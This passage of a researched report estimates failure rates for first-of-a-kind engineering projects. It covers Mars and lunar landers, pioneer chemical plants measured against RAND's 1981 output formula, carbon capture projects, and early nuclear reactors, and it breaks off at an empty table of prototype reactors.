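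Tight budgets are part of the explanation for lost probes. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages NASA's Mars missions, found in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space* (2000) that the Polar Lander's team had to reach the surface for about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, which was itself cheap by earlier standards. But budgets can't explain everything, since Pathfinder worked and Mars Observer failed despite costing $813 million.

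Recent newcomers to Mars have done better than earlier ones. The first Mars missions of the Soviet Union, the United States and Japan all failed, and Europe's was a partial success. The first missions of India and the United Arab Emirates succeeded, as did the first that China flew on its own. These newcomers could draw on decades of other countries' experience, and the Emirates built their orbiter with an American university laboratory. An agency's engineers therefore know more than its own mission count suggests.

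Landing is harder to learn from others' experience. NASA has succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts at a soft landing on Mars, while all other space programs have succeeded in 1 of 7. That one success was China's Zhurong rover, which landed safely in 2021 on the country's first attempt.

### Lunar landings since 2019

Robotic landings on the Moon give a fresher comparison, because so many new operators have tried. These are the attempts from January 2019 to June 2025:

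| Date | Lander | Operator | First attempt? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2019 | Chang'e 4 | China | No | Worked |
| Apr 2019 | Beresheet | SpaceIL (Israel) | Yes | Crashed |
| Sep 2019 | Chandrayaan-2 | India | Yes | Crashed |
| Dec 2020 | Chang'e 5 | China | No | Worked |
| Apr 2023 | Hakuto-R 1 | ispace (Japan) | Yes | Crashed |
| Aug 2023 | Luna 25 | Russia | Yes, since Soviet times | Crashed |
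| Aug 2023 | Chandrayaan-3 | India | No | Worked |
| Jan 2024 | Peregrine | Astrobotic (US) | Yes | Leaked propellant, never reached the Moon |
| Jan 2024 | SLIM | Japan's space agency | Yes | Landed nose-down, partly worked |
| Feb 2024 | Odysseus | Intuitive Machines (US) | Yes | Tipped over, partly worked |
| Jun 2024 | Chang'e 6 | China | No | Worked |
| Mar 2025 | Blue Ghost 1 | Firefly (US) | Yes | Worked |
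| Mar 2025 | Athena | Intuitive Machines (US) | No | Fell on its side, soon lost power |
| Jun 2025 | Resilience | ispace (Japan) | No | Crashed |

Five of the eight first attempts failed outright (63%), two partly worked, and only Blue Ghost did everything its owner wanted. That is close to the 71% failure rate for newcomers' first rockets. Of the six later attempts, two failed (33%), counting Athena as a failure. The 95% intervals are 31% to 86% for first attempts and 10% to 70% for later ones, so the numbers alone can't establish that experience helped. China also made three of the four successful later landings. (The list leaves out OMOTENASHI, a tiny Japanese craft that lost contact in 2022 before it could try to land.)

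Individual cases suggest that experience helps when a team fixes the right thing. After Chandrayaan-2 crashed, India's engineers gave its successor more fuel, stronger legs and a much larger target area, and it landed. Intuitive Machines had trouble with its laser altimeters on both flights, for different reasons. When the first ispace lander flew over a crater's rim, its software rejected the sudden change in measured altitude as a sensor fault. The lander then hovered about five kilometres up until its fuel ran out. The company had moved the landing site after the design review, and its simulations had not adequately covered the new terrain.

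### Four losses, step by step

Mars Observer's main engines burned a fuel and an oxidiser that ignite on contact. Helium was to push both liquids towards the engines through partly shared plumbing. One-way check valves were supposed to keep the oxidiser out of that plumbing. Planners originally meant to pressurise the tanks five days after launch. In February 1992, after other spacecraft had trouble with early pressurisation, managers postponed this until the probe neared Mars, according to *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss*, a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. The valves, which were intended for five days near Earth, therefore had to hold for eleven months, much of it in the cold.

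On 21 August 1993, Mars Observer switched off its transmitter to protect it from the shock of firing explosive valves, and began to pressurise its tanks with helium. Controllers expected to hear from it again after 14 minutes but never did. With no data from those minutes, NASA's investigators assessed 59 possible failures and chose one as the most probable. They think a gram or two of oxidiser seeped past the check valves during the cruise and condensed in the cold pipes, and that the helium then swept it into the fuel line, where it ignited and burst the tubing. They calculated that 20 milligrams of burning oxidiser could heat a centimetre of the titanium tube enough to destroy nearly all its strength. Escaping helium would have set the probe spinning too fast to communicate.

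There is good evidence for the leak but weaker evidence for the explosion. After the loss, JPL tested valves identical to the probe's and found a surprising amount of leakage within two weeks. Most of the tests that mixed fuel and oxidiser produced no pressure surge, though one with four grams of oxidiser reached 4,500 pounds per square inch. The investigators also considered three other causes possible. *Irretrievability* uses this case to argue that tests on Earth can't faithfully reproduce a mission. They can't reproduce eleven months of weightlessness, but an ordinary bench test was enough to show that this type of valve leaked.

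The Mars Climate Orbiter steadied itself with spinning wheels. Sunlight pressed unevenly on the probe because its solar panel stuck out on one side, and the wheels gradually sped up to compensate. Thrusters fired to slow the wheels, and each firing also pushed the probe slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated these pushes for the navigators in pound-force-seconds instead of the required newton-seconds, so they underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) adds that the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. The project had dropped a plan to flip the probe daily, which would have balanced the effect of sunlight, and nobody had told the navigators how this would affect the trajectory.

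The navigators noticed a problem in April 1999, within a week of starting to use the program's files. It was hard to diagnose because they tracked the probe by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only motion towards or away from Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly sideways. They also relied on email instead of the formal system for reporting anomalies.

The final course correction, on 15 September, aimed for a closest approach of 226 kilometres above Mars. Over the following week the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. The probe could survive an approach as low as about 80 kilometres. Team members discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the path, but had not prepared one and did not attempt it. On 23 September the signal vanished behind Mars 49 seconds early. Later calculations put the closest approach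 at 57 kilometres.

The Mars Polar Lander arrived ten weeks later. It was to unfold its three legs about 1,500 metres up, and a magnetic sensor in each leg would detect the ground and trigger engine shutdown. But the jolt of unfolding could trip a sensor, typically for 5 to 33 milliseconds. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. At 40 metres it checked the sensors, found no false signals, and began to act on touchdown records, but it had never erased the false one. The engines would have stopped at once, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

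For the next lander, engineers added one software instruction that erases the false record. The mission's top-level requirements had prohibited using the sensor data until the lander was just above the ground, but the software requirements omitted this rule, so nobody tested for it. JPL's investigators judged that the project had inadequately verified 14 of the 44 functions they rated, including touchdown sensing.

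Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior JPL specialists had listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but the description they got from Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, left them with no concerns. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the diagnosis rests on later tests. Engineers twice unfolded the legs of a sister lander in a cold vacuum chamber, and both times the signals would have shut the engines down early. The investigators had little doubt about the cause, though they couldn't exclude six other causes.

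Viking 1 was lost only after it had operated on Mars for more than six years, far longer than the 90 days NASA had planned. By January 1982, three of its four batteries were fading. One of its two radio receivers had failed, and the other was permanently wired to the steerable main antenna. All communication in both directions now depended on the program that pointed that antenna at Earth (Mudgway, 1983, *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*).

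In November 1982, controllers sent the lander new software to manage its batteries. According to *Irretrievability*, the update accidentally overwrote the antenna-pointing software. Mudgway's account fits this, since the signal failed to appear after one of the command sequences, but nobody could inspect the lander's memory to confirm it. Engineers spent months sending commands based on what might have gone wrong. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) mentions one last hope, an internal program that would start a transmission without a command from Earth. Engineers planned to listen for it on 5 May 1983, but the lander stayed silent. The lander originally had a second command receiver, and the same update might have been recoverable while that receiver still worked.

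### Difficult first attempts that worked

The next five missions are famous because they succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate a success rate. But they show what careful teams did about the things they couldn't test. Few of the missions went entirely to plan.

**The Viking landings.** Before 1976, the Soviet Union had sent four landers to Mars and received only a few seconds of signal from the surface. NASA landed both Vikings. Its engineers had tested the parachute by releasing full-size dummy landers from balloons at heights where Earth's air is as thin as Mars's. They gave each landing engine 18 small nozzles to spread the exhaust and disturb the soil less. They sent two complete spacecraft and kept each lander attached to its orbiter until controllers had approved a site. When photographs showed that the first site was too rough, NASA gave up its planned 4 July landing and spent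 another 16 days finding a better site.

Both Viking landers needed some luck as well as good engineering to land safely, because nobody could test the complete descent or see the ground well enough to know it was safe. The orbiters' pictures didn't show anything smaller than a football pitch, but a knee-high rock could have wrecked a lander. Viking 1 landed about eight metres from a boulder two metres wide, and Viking 2 came to rest tilted, apparently with one leg on a rock.

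**Apollo 11.** NASA approached the first crewed Moon landing in stages. Five robotic Surveyor landers had shown that the surface would bear a spacecraft's weight. The lunar module flew in Earth orbit without a crew in 1968 and with one in March 1969. In May 1969 the Apollo 10 crew took it to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface. That left the final descent, the touchdown and the takeoff untested. For most of the descent the crew could abort and fly back up, but the engine that lifted them off the Moon had no backup.

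During the Apollo 11 landing in July 1969, unneeded radar signals overloaded the guidance computer and set off alarms. The programmers had prepared for overload, so the software restarted and dropped its less important tasks. Neil Armstrong then saw that the computer was steering towards a field of boulders, took over and flew past it, landing with less than a minute of fuel to spare. The Apollo programme had learned some of its earlier lessons from serious failures, including a fire that killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967.

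Europe's Huygens probe landed on Saturn's moon Titan in January 2005, after seven years attached to NASA's Cassini orbiter. Engineers had dropped a full-scale model from a balloon over Sweden to test the parachutes. Haze hid Titan's surface, so they designed the probe to cope with landing on either liquid or solid ground. Huygens sent its data to Cassini over two radio channels.

Huygens was designed to send its data to Cassini over two channels, and both had trouble. In 2000, with the probe already on its way, engineers sent Cassini a simulated Huygens signal and found that its receiver couldn't handle the expected Doppler shift. This design error would have ruined most of the data. The engineers couldn't replace the receiver, but they had four years to change Cassini's route and so reduce the shift. When Huygens arrived, an operating error disabled one channel, because nobody had included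 the command to switch on part of its receiver. About half the pictures were lost, but most other data arrived on the second channel, which served as a backup.

**Curiosity's sky crane.** At about 900 kilograms, the Curiosity rover was too heavy for the airbags that had protected earlier rovers. NASA lowered it to the Martian surface in August 2012 on cables from a hovering, rocket-powered platform. Beforehand, engineers opened the parachute in a wind tunnel, flew the landing radar on a helicopter and a jet, and lowered a test rover on its cables. They could not fly the whole sequence on Earth, where gravity is more than two and a half times as strong as on Mars, so they relied on computer simulation to test how the parts would work together.

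The design also avoided the Polar Lander's weaknesses. Its computer detected touchdown from a lasting drop in the thrust needed to hold the platform up, so a brief jolt could not trigger a false detection. The spacecraft sent data throughout the descent, so engineers would have had data on any crash. It still had only one parachute and no way to recover if a cable jammed. Nine years later, NASA landed the Perseverance rover the same way.

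NASA folded the James Webb Space Telescope to fit inside its rocket and unfolded it in space over two weeks, ending in January 2022. The telescope was headed for a point about 1.5 million kilometres away, too far for any repair crew to reach. NASA counted 344 single points of failure, most of them in the unfolding. Engineers had practised the unfolding on the ground and spent about 100 days testing the mirrors and instruments in a cold vacuum chamber. No chamber could hold the whole observatory with its tennis-court-sized sunshield open, so nobody had tested the complete telescope unfolded in cold and weightlessness before launch.

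The ground tests found serious faults. The sunshield tore during an unfolding test in 2017, and fasteners shook loose during a noise test the following year. Unlike a lander, Webb could also stop partway through its deployment. When some motors ran warm, controllers paused the unfolding, turned the telescope to cool the motors and then carried on. Every release device worked. The testing and repairs were expensive, and the telescope cost about $10 billion and launched more than a decade later than NASA first planned.

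## Plant data: new industrial processes in their first year

New chemical plants seldom fail as visibly as rockets and landers do. A plant in trouble usually starts up late, keeps stopping, and makes less than its owners planned. A pioneer plant is the first commercial plant to use a new or substantially changed process. Much of the public evidence on pioneer plants goes back to a 1981 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute then advising the US Department of Energy.

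The department wanted to know what to expect of plants that would make liquid fuel from coal and oil shale. Too few such plants existed to analyse, so Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, gathered records from comparable chemical, refining and mineral plants. Thirty-four companies supplied data on 44 plants in the United States and Canada, which together had cost $7.5 billion in 1980 dollars. Each record had more than 400 items, and the companies estimated that documenting a plant took about six months and $10,000. They gave the data in confidence, so RAND did not name the plants or print scatter plots that might let a competitor identify one.

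### Half the plants missed their target

Planners usually assume a plant will produce 85% to 95% of its design capacity and lose the rest to maintenance. Merrow and colleagues compared this with actual output in months 7 to 12 after start-up. They left out the first six months because even good plants need some repairs and adjustment then. Many plants had no usable records beyond the first year, but they thought this mattered little, since a plant that still runs badly after twelve months usually needs a lot of new investment.

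Output figures existed for 43 plants, which averaged 72% of design capacity. Twenty-two of them (51%, 95% interval 37% to 65%) produced less than 85% of design capacity. Ten (23%) ran at half capacity or less, including three that ran at a quarter or less. The owners later permanently lowered the official capacity of many of the ten, and most reported losing money on them.

A performance shortfall can ruin a plant's finances even if nothing breaks beyond repair. RAND's example is a $1.6 billion plant designed to make 50,000 barrels of shale oil a day. At 85% of capacity, it could earn a 15% return by selling oil at just under $40 a barrel. At 50%, it would need more than $60. Three years at 30% would raise the required price above $50 even if the plant then ran at 90% for the rest of its life.

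### New steps and solid materials

Merrow and colleagues divided each plant into steps that each make one chemical or physical change to the material. They counted a step as new if nobody had used its technology commercially before. Plants with more new steps tended to have lower output (correlation −0.67). The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94% of design capacity, and the other 34 averaged 66%.

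The number of new steps predicted output better than their share of all steps (−0.51) or of the plant's cost (−0.33). This makes sense for a plant that runs continuously, because one stopped step can halt everything connected to it. If proven steps hardly ever fail, a plant with three new steps out of four is about as risky as one with three new steps out of twelve.

Output had almost no correlation with a plant's design capacity (+0.09), total cost (+0.07) or completion date (+0.02). Complexity seemed to matter slightly, but the effect disappeared after controlling for new steps and the other main predictors.

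The 15 plants that mainly processed or produced solids averaged 49% of capacity, compared with 84% for the 28 that handled liquids and gases. Thirteen of the 15 solids plants (87%) missed the target of 85%, compared with 9 of the other 28 (32%). A planner who applied the overall miss rate of 51% to a new ore-processing plant would be far too optimistic.

### Heat and mass balances

The strongest predictor was how much of the plant's heat and mass balance came from records of real plants (+0.76). A heat and mass balance is a set of equations that accounts for all the material and energy entering and leaving each step. Engineers use it to size each reactor, pipe, pump and heater.

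The equations rest on the exact principle that matter and energy don't disappear, but engineers also need to know how much of a chemical will react, how cleanly a mixture will separate and how much heat will escape. If nobody has run the step before, they have to estimate these quantities from theory or small-scale experiments, and slight errors can have large effects.

Suppose a reactor is meant to turn 100 tonnes of raw material an hour into product. In theory, 90% of what enters will react on each pass, and the plant sends the rest back to the inlet. The reactor must therefore take in 111 tonnes an hour (100/0.9), and the return line must carry 11. If only 80% reacts, full output requires an intake of 125 tonnes and a return flow of 25. A return line that can carry only 11 tonnes limits the intake to about 56, and the plant makes 44 tonnes of product an hour. An error of ten percentage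 points in one estimate has cut output by more than half. In practice, designers leave some spare capacity, and operators can sometimes discard the surplus unreacted material, but both cost money.

The position of a new step also matters. Engineers can take nearly all the balances from earlier plants if only the last of ten steps is new, but if the first is new, they have to guess what it will send to the other nine. Merrow and colleagues suspected that this was why the balances helped predict output even after they had accounted for the number of new steps. That number alone explained about 45% of the variation in output between plants, and adding the balances raised this to 80%.

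On average, engineers for solids plants had real data for only 26% of the balances, compared with 69% for other plants. The researchers strongly suspected that theory and instruments were much cruder for solids than for fluids.

### RAND's formula, with an example

Merrow and colleagues combined four predictors in a regression, a formula fitted to the data so as to minimise its errors:

Output = 85.77 − 9.69N + 0.33B − 4.12W − 17.91S

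Output is the plant's production in months 7 to 12, as a percentage of design capacity. N is the number of new steps, and B is the percentage of the heat and mass balance equations based on real plants. W is the engineers' rating, from 0 to 5, of how much trouble waste handling caused during development. S is 1 for a solids plant and 0 for any other.

Take a solids plant with three new steps and typical values for the rest. The table compares it with a plant that has the same number of new steps but handles liquids or gases:

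| Term | Solids plant | Effect on output | Liquids or gas plant | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 85.8 | | 85.8 |
| New steps | 3 | −29.1 | 3 | −29.1 |
| Balances from real plants | 26% | +8.6 | 69% | +22.8 |
| Waste trouble | 2.4 | −9.9 | 1.8 | −7.4 |
| Solids | Yes | −17.9 | No | 0 |
| Predicted output | | 37.5% | | 72.1% |

The solids plant would produce little more than a third of its design capacity. The formula's standard error is 9.3 percentage points, which gives a rough 95% range of 19% to 56%. Even 56% is far below the usual target. If the engineers had real data for every balance, the prediction would rise by 24 points to 62%. Better knowledge would remove much of the shortfall, but in RAND's data that knowledge came from plants somebody had already run.

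The formula explains about 90% of the variation in output and comes within 10 percentage points for three-quarters of the plants. It would probably do less well on new plants, because the researchers chose its four predictors from a long list and checked its accuracy on the same 43 plants. Engineers also rated the waste trouble after the plants were built, when they may have remembered more difficulty at plants that ran badly. For a liquids plant with no new steps, complete balances and no waste trouble, the formula gives an implausibly high 119% of design capacity. Plants do occasionally exceed their design capacity, but seldom by that much.

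Merrow and colleagues were more confident about whether each factor raised or lowered output than about the exact numbers, and they suggested that companies recalibrate the formula with their own records. The formula is probably most useful for telling risky projects from safe ones.

### Which plants RAND could see

The companies volunteered and had the final say over which plants to include. RAND asked them not to pick a plant just because it had gone badly or well, but could not check whether they complied. It also asked for larger and more innovative plants than average, and for fewer that handled gas, because it wanted a sample that resembled synthetic fuel plants. As a result, 51% overstates the failure rate for chemical plants in general.

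The figure may be too low for pioneer plants. Nine of the 43 had no new steps, and they did well on average. If all nine met the target, 22 of the other 34 (65%) missed it. The sample also leaves out projects that companies cancelled before construction. RAND dropped another 14 of its original 58 plants because important data were missing, and how those plants performed is unknown.

The plants are also old, and their engineers had far less computing power than engineers have now. Some of the shortfall came from the companies' own choices. To get the best possible plant, they often introduced several new steps at once when they could have tried them one at a time. A more cautious team with the same engineering ability would have had fewer failures.

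### What later records show

A RAND follow-up five years later found no improvement in solids plants. Merrow (1986), in *A Quantitative Assessment of R&D Requirements for Solids Processing Technology*, traced their main problems to physical and mechanical difficulties such as abrasion, corrosion and moving the material, which usually caused more trouble than the chemistry. Decades later, Nikolopoulos, in *Driving Success in Innovative Technology Projects*, reported much the same pattern from the files of Independent Project Analysis (IPA), a consultancy Merrow founded.

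*The Successful Management of New Technology Projects* (Merrow 2024) draws on IPA's data from almost 1,300 projects with some new technology, far more than RAND had. About half only combined proven steps in a new way, and 4% used a substantially or entirely new process. In plants that handle liquids and gases, each new step lowered output in the second six months by 2.6%. In plants that handle uniform solids, the loss was nearly 8% per step, and plants with three new steps produced 65% of their planned output. In plants that handle mixed solids, such as raw ore, household waste or used plastic, those with three new steps produced less than half of what their owners expected and took more than a year to reach steady operation.

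These losses don't show that engineers have improved, though they look milder than RAND's 9.69 points per step. IPA compares output with the plan, while RAND compared it with design capacity, which is usually higher. If planners assumed 85% to 95% of design capacity, then 65% of plan is about 55% to 62% of capacity. IPA's sample also includes many modest changes. Merrow thinks companies have got worse at introducing new processes since the 1980s, because they do it less often and have let their development teams shrink. He describes recent recycling and renewable-energy projects as failing "often spectacularly", but doesn't give a rate.

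With its larger sample, IPA revised one of RAND's conclusions. In 1981, RAND found that joining proven steps for the first time had no measurable effect on output after controlling for other factors. IPA found that each new combination lowered a plant's output by 4.7% of its rated capacity, after controlling for new steps. RAND's sample was probably too small to detect this. Project teams often assume that such combinations carry no technical risk, much as NASA's teams did with proven parts in new settings.

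IPA sells advice on avoiding these failures, and outsiders can't examine its data. Its start-up averages may also be too favourable. IPA's *The Lost Art of Technology Innovation in the Process Industry* explains that they leave out plants that never reached steady operation, since those plants' start-up time would be infinite.

Low output isn't always the designers' fault. IPA's *Closing the Operational Performance Gap* reports that business decisions cause poor early operation more often than technical problems do. Of the projects it examined that made less than 80% of their rated capacity in the first year for outside reasons, about half had misjudged the market. RAND tried to exclude such cases by asking separately about periods of weak demand or short supplies. Unfinished construction can also hurt early operation. When oil and gas companies left fabrication work to complete offshore,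 they had a 65% chance of an operating problem in the first year, according to a 2014 study cited in IPA's *Avoiding Early Operability Problems in Industrial Projects*.

Cost overruns are even weaker evidence about new technology, because a plant can go badly over budget without being first-of-a-kind. IPA (2025) compared 12 completed low-carbon projects, such as biofuel and hydrogen plants, with 436 other projects of similar complexity from the same years. The low-carbon projects cost 31% more than planned and took 46% longer, even though all 12 used commercially proven technology. The others came in on budget on average and took 25% longer than planned. IPA's explanation is that companies started building before they had finished planning in order to meet subsidy deadlines, though 12 projects are too few to prove this.

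### Pilot plants and simulation

If missing data cause much of the trouble, companies could first collect the data in a pilot plant, which runs all or nearly all of the process at a fraction of its eventual size. RAND found no relationship between pilot plants and later output, but gaps in its data made this hard to test. Companies also tend to build pilots for their riskiest processes, which could hide any benefit.

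IPA has firmer evidence that pilots help, but also that they often fall short. Among chemical projects, pilots that included every step supplied the essential design data 70% of the time, at a median cost of $15 million. Smaller rigs that tested only part of the process cost about half as much but succeeded only 40% of the time. A partial test can miss problems that develop slowly. For instance, if a plant recycles some of its material, a trace impurity can build up over weeks, and a test that passes the material through only once won't show the buildup.

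Simulation can sometimes replace these tests. Merrow reports that one process with two new steps went straight from the laboratory to a commercial plant 350,000 times larger, and worked. It handled only liquids and gases, which engineers can model well. Solids are harder to model, because a small crusher may produce a quite different mix of particle sizes from a large one.

Sometimes designers lack information about the raw material. One company designed a plant to recycle a type of plastic after the chemistry had worked very well in the laboratory with a simulated feedstock. Partway through the commercial project, the team discovered that real waste plastic came with dirt, cigarette butts and chewing gum. The process could not handle one of the contaminants, so the company stopped to build a pilot plant. A more careful designer would surely have asked for a sample of real waste, even if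 a better chemist might not have predicted which contaminant would cause the problem.

Merrow and colleagues noticed in 1981 that unforeseen problems often looked obvious afterwards. Somebody would recall that an impurity had been known since 1963, or that everyone knew a certain material set like concrete. In those cases the knowledge existed but didn't reach the design team. A designer who had read everything might have avoided those failures, but reading can't supply data that nobody has collected.

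### Synthetic fuels

RAND has little evidence on synthetic fuels and other new energy processes. In an earlier phase of their work, its researchers looked at ten such projects, and the cost estimates for all ten rose sharply. Companies built only four of the plants, and three of those performed poorly. With only four plants, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 30% to 95%.

The data on chemical plants gave Merrow and colleagues a better reason to worry about the planned synthetic fuel plants. Most of these would process solids such as coal or shale, and nearly all would need special ways to handle waste. The formula predicts lower output for plants with either feature, even if they include no new process steps. The researchers expected later copies of a plant to do markedly better, since the first would supply measured heat and mass balances, but they could not test this with their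 data.

A recent biofuel project, a large plant meant to turn several raw materials into aviation fuel, ran into the same difficulty. According to Merrow, another firm had already used the technology, but the team couldn't get its data and skipped a pilot plant to save time. When laboratory tests showed fouling, the engineers added a second reactor. To cope with contaminants they hadn't fully identified, they added more catalyst. Extra equipment protects against a known risk of known size, and these engineers knew neither. Well into the detailed design, they concluded that they couldn't make the heat and mass balances add up, and the company paused the project indefinitely. Merrow says he has seen almost the same sequence many times.

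### Carbon capture

Carbon capture plants separate carbon dioxide from exhaust or natural gas so that operators can pump it underground. Their published failure rates are very high, but most count cancelled plans as failures. Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell (2024), in *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage*, found that 88% of the capacity planned between 1972 and 2018 never came into operation. The figure for electricity generation was over 90%, about twice the 45% they calculated for early American nuclear plans.

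Many of those projects failed for lack of money. Clean Air Task Force's *Carbon capture and storage* (2024) points out that nobody will pay to bury carbon dioxide unless a government rewards it or penalises the alternative. The group supports carbon capture, but its account fits the technology's history. Inventors patented the main separation process in the 1930s, and gas companies have used it for decades. Capturing carbon dioxide from a power station's exhaust is harder, though, and the American record there is poor. Food & Water Watch (2025), which campaigns against the technology, reports that of 11 large demonstration projects the US Department of Energy selected, only three were operating in mid-2025. Of the five at commercial power plants, only Petra Nova in Texas ever started up, and its first run lasted less than four years.

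Norway's two offshore storage projects are better evidence about first attempts, because both went into operation. Sleipner, on a gas platform in the North Sea, has stored carbon dioxide under the seabed since 1996. It averaged 0.8 million tonnes a year over its first 20 years against a design capacity of 1 million. That would be a slight shortfall by RAND's measure, but it happened because the field produced less gas than planned, leaving less carbon dioxide to store.

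Snøhvit, farther north, did have a technical problem. Operators began injecting carbon dioxide there in 2008, and the underground pressure gradually rose because the gas could not spread through as much of the rock as geologists had expected. In 2011 they switched to a different rock formation, which responded better. Even the most careful design could not have shown in advance how the first formation would behave, but the operators noticed the rising pressure and had another place to inject the gas.

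Critics judge the wider record much more harshly. The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis reviewed 13 flagship projects and concluded that failure and underperformance were normal. Oil Change International, another campaign group, examined six leading plants and found that each either ran at an estimated 10% to 60% of capacity or was designed to capture only part of its site's emissions. A plant designed to capture a small share of emissions may be bad climate policy, but it isn't an engineering failure. Both supporters and critics have relied on well-known projects, so neither side's list is a good basis for estimating a failure rate.

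Companies have opened many more plants since then. The Journal of Petroleum Technology reported a 2025 industry count of 77 operating facilities, up from 50 a year earlier, with a combined capacity of 64 million tonnes a year. The International Energy Agency lists major openings in Norway, China and North America during 2025, along with further delays and cancellations elsewhere. These counts give the plants' capacity, but comparing the plants with RAND's 43 would require their owners to publish how much carbon dioxide each one captured in months 7 to 12.

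## Operating histories: the first reactors of new designs

A new nuclear reactor, like a new chemical plant, can open late and produce less than planned, but its fuel can also melt. These outcomes should be counted separately, because a reactor that opens ten years late and then runs safely is very different from one whose fuel melts. Start-up, the moment most like a rocket's first launch, has usually gone well.

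### Starting in stages

In a reactor, each nucleus that splits releases heat and a few neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Engineers write k for the average number of new splits each split causes. The chain reaction dies out if k is below 1, holds steady if k is 1 (the reactor is "critical"), and grows if k is above 1.

The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team first reached that point on 2 December 1942 with Chicago Pile-1, a stack of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. The pile worked the first time. The team had already built about 30 smaller ones, none large enough to go critical, to measure how the materials behaved.

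They could also measure how close the pile was to going critical. If k is below 1, every neutron from an outside source starts a chain that dies out after an average of

M = 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons. M is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99, so 1/M falls to zero as the pile approaches criticality. Suppose 1/M is 0.30 with 40 layers and 0.18 with 48. A straight line through those points reaches zero at 60 layers. The builders can add a few more layers, measure again and correct the forecast well before they get there. Fermi's team did this as the pile grew, and on the last day they pulled out the final control rod in steps, comparing the neutron count with Fermi's prediction each time.

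They also left a wide margin. About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 emerge seconds or more after the split. As long as k stays below about 1.0065, the reaction can't grow without these late neutrons, so people have time to respond. Chicago Pile-1 reached only about 1.0006, and its power doubled roughly every two minutes. Fermi stopped it at half a watt, too little heat to damage anything.

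A margin can even cover an effect that nobody predicted. In September 1944 engineers started the B Reactor at Hanford, Washington, the first large reactor built to make plutonium. Within about a day its power fell to zero, and some hours later it began to recover. The cause was xenon-135, which the reaction produces and which absorbs neutrons very strongly. The physicists had asked for 1,500 fuel channels, but the cautious engineers at DuPont, the contractor, had provided 2,004. Fuel in the extra channels was enough to overcome the xenon.

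Engineers used a similar staged approach to test whether a reactor could safely boil its cooling water. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) recounts that most experts expected steam bubbles to make a reactor erratic, while Samuel Untermyer of Argonne National Laboratory thought they would slow the reaction until it stopped. His team built BORAX-I in the Idaho desert and put it through a series of power surges, and it shut itself down as he had predicted. In July 1954 they deliberately destroyed it with a much larger surge, which threw pieces of fuel 200 to 300 feet. *The Technology of Nuclear Reactor Safety* (Thompson and Beckerley, 1964) lists that test among those where people misjudged the effect of a change in the chain reaction. The team had correctly predicted the direction of the effect but not its size, and the mistake did little harm because the site was remote.

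### Four reactors that melted fuel

Experimental Breeder Reactor I (EBR-I), also in Idaho, became the first reactor to generate useful electricity in 1951. It used liquid metal as a coolant and was a fast reactor, meaning that nothing in the core slowed the neutrons down. Its operators had found that under unusual conditions the reaction strengthened as the power rose, when it should have weakened. On 29 November 1955 they ran a test to learn why. According to Idaho National Laboratory, they stopped the coolant flow and disconnected the automatic shutdown, after warning the Atomic Energy Commission that mistiming the shutdown could melt the core.

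They planned to stop at 1,500 kilowatts, but an assistant misunderstood the order and used the slow control rods. In a growing chain reaction, power follows

P = P₀e^(t/T)

where T, the period, is the time in which power grows by a factor of about 2.7. With a period of one minute, a delay of two seconds adds 3%. With a period of one second, it multiplies the power by more than seven. EBR-I's period had fallen below a second, and a later reconstruction put the peak at about 9,000 kilowatts. Roughly half the core melted.

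The usual explanation for the EBR-I meltdown is that the fuel rods bent. According to the nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2022), heat could make the upper support plate bow and spread the rods apart, which weakened the reaction. But if the rods heated before the plate, they expanded and squeezed together, which strengthened the reaction. To investigate, the laboratory fitted a new core in 1957 that held the fuel rigid. The question stayed open, and Lellouche (1975), in *The EBR-I Incident*, found that an effect in the coolant matched the measurements far better than bending did. The designers had missed something important, but the core melted during a deliberately risky experiment, four years after start-up.

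The other three accidents involved blocked coolant. The Sodium Reactor Experiment in California used liquid sodium as a coolant and graphite to slow the neutrons. In July 1959 an organic liquid that cooled a pump seal leaked into the sodium and broke down into carbon deposits, which clogged the fuel channels. The operators saw odd temperatures but kept running the reactor, on and off, for about two weeks. Thirteen of its 43 fuel elements were damaged.

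Fermi 1, near Detroit, was a much larger fast reactor than EBR-I. Its designers had added zirconium plates at the bottom of the vessel to protect it if the core melted. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*, one plate came loose in October 1966 and blocked about 97% of the coolant flow to two fuel assemblies, which partly melted. Engineers later concluded that the accident the plates were meant to guard against could not happen. They left the plates out and restarted the reactor several years later.

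Lucens, a small Swiss reactor in a rock cavern, used heavy water to slow the neutrons and carbon dioxide gas to cool the fuel. Moisture got into the gas circuit during a shutdown and corroded the magnesium alloy around the fuel. After the restart in January 1969, the corrosion debris blocked the gas flow, and a fuel element overheated, melted and burst its pressure tube. The cavern contained most of the radioactivity, but the owners never ran the reactor again.

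A sensor that measures total coolant flow can easily miss one blocked channel, and there was no equivalent of Fermi's neutron count to warn of the danger. The designers had mostly got the nuclear physics right but had overlooked seal fluid, a loose plate and damp metal.

### How many prototypes had no such accident

Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues (2010), in *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs*, list 19 major fast breeders, which are reactors meant to make more plutonium than they use. Seventeen had run by 2010. The IAEA's *Fast Reactor Database 2006 Update* (2006), from the International Atomic Energy Agency, counts 16 with slightly different criteria. For high-temperature gas reactors, Idaho National Laboratory lists seven before China's recent plant. Two smaller families complete the comparison:

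| Type | Reactors that ran | Melted fuel |
|---|---|---|
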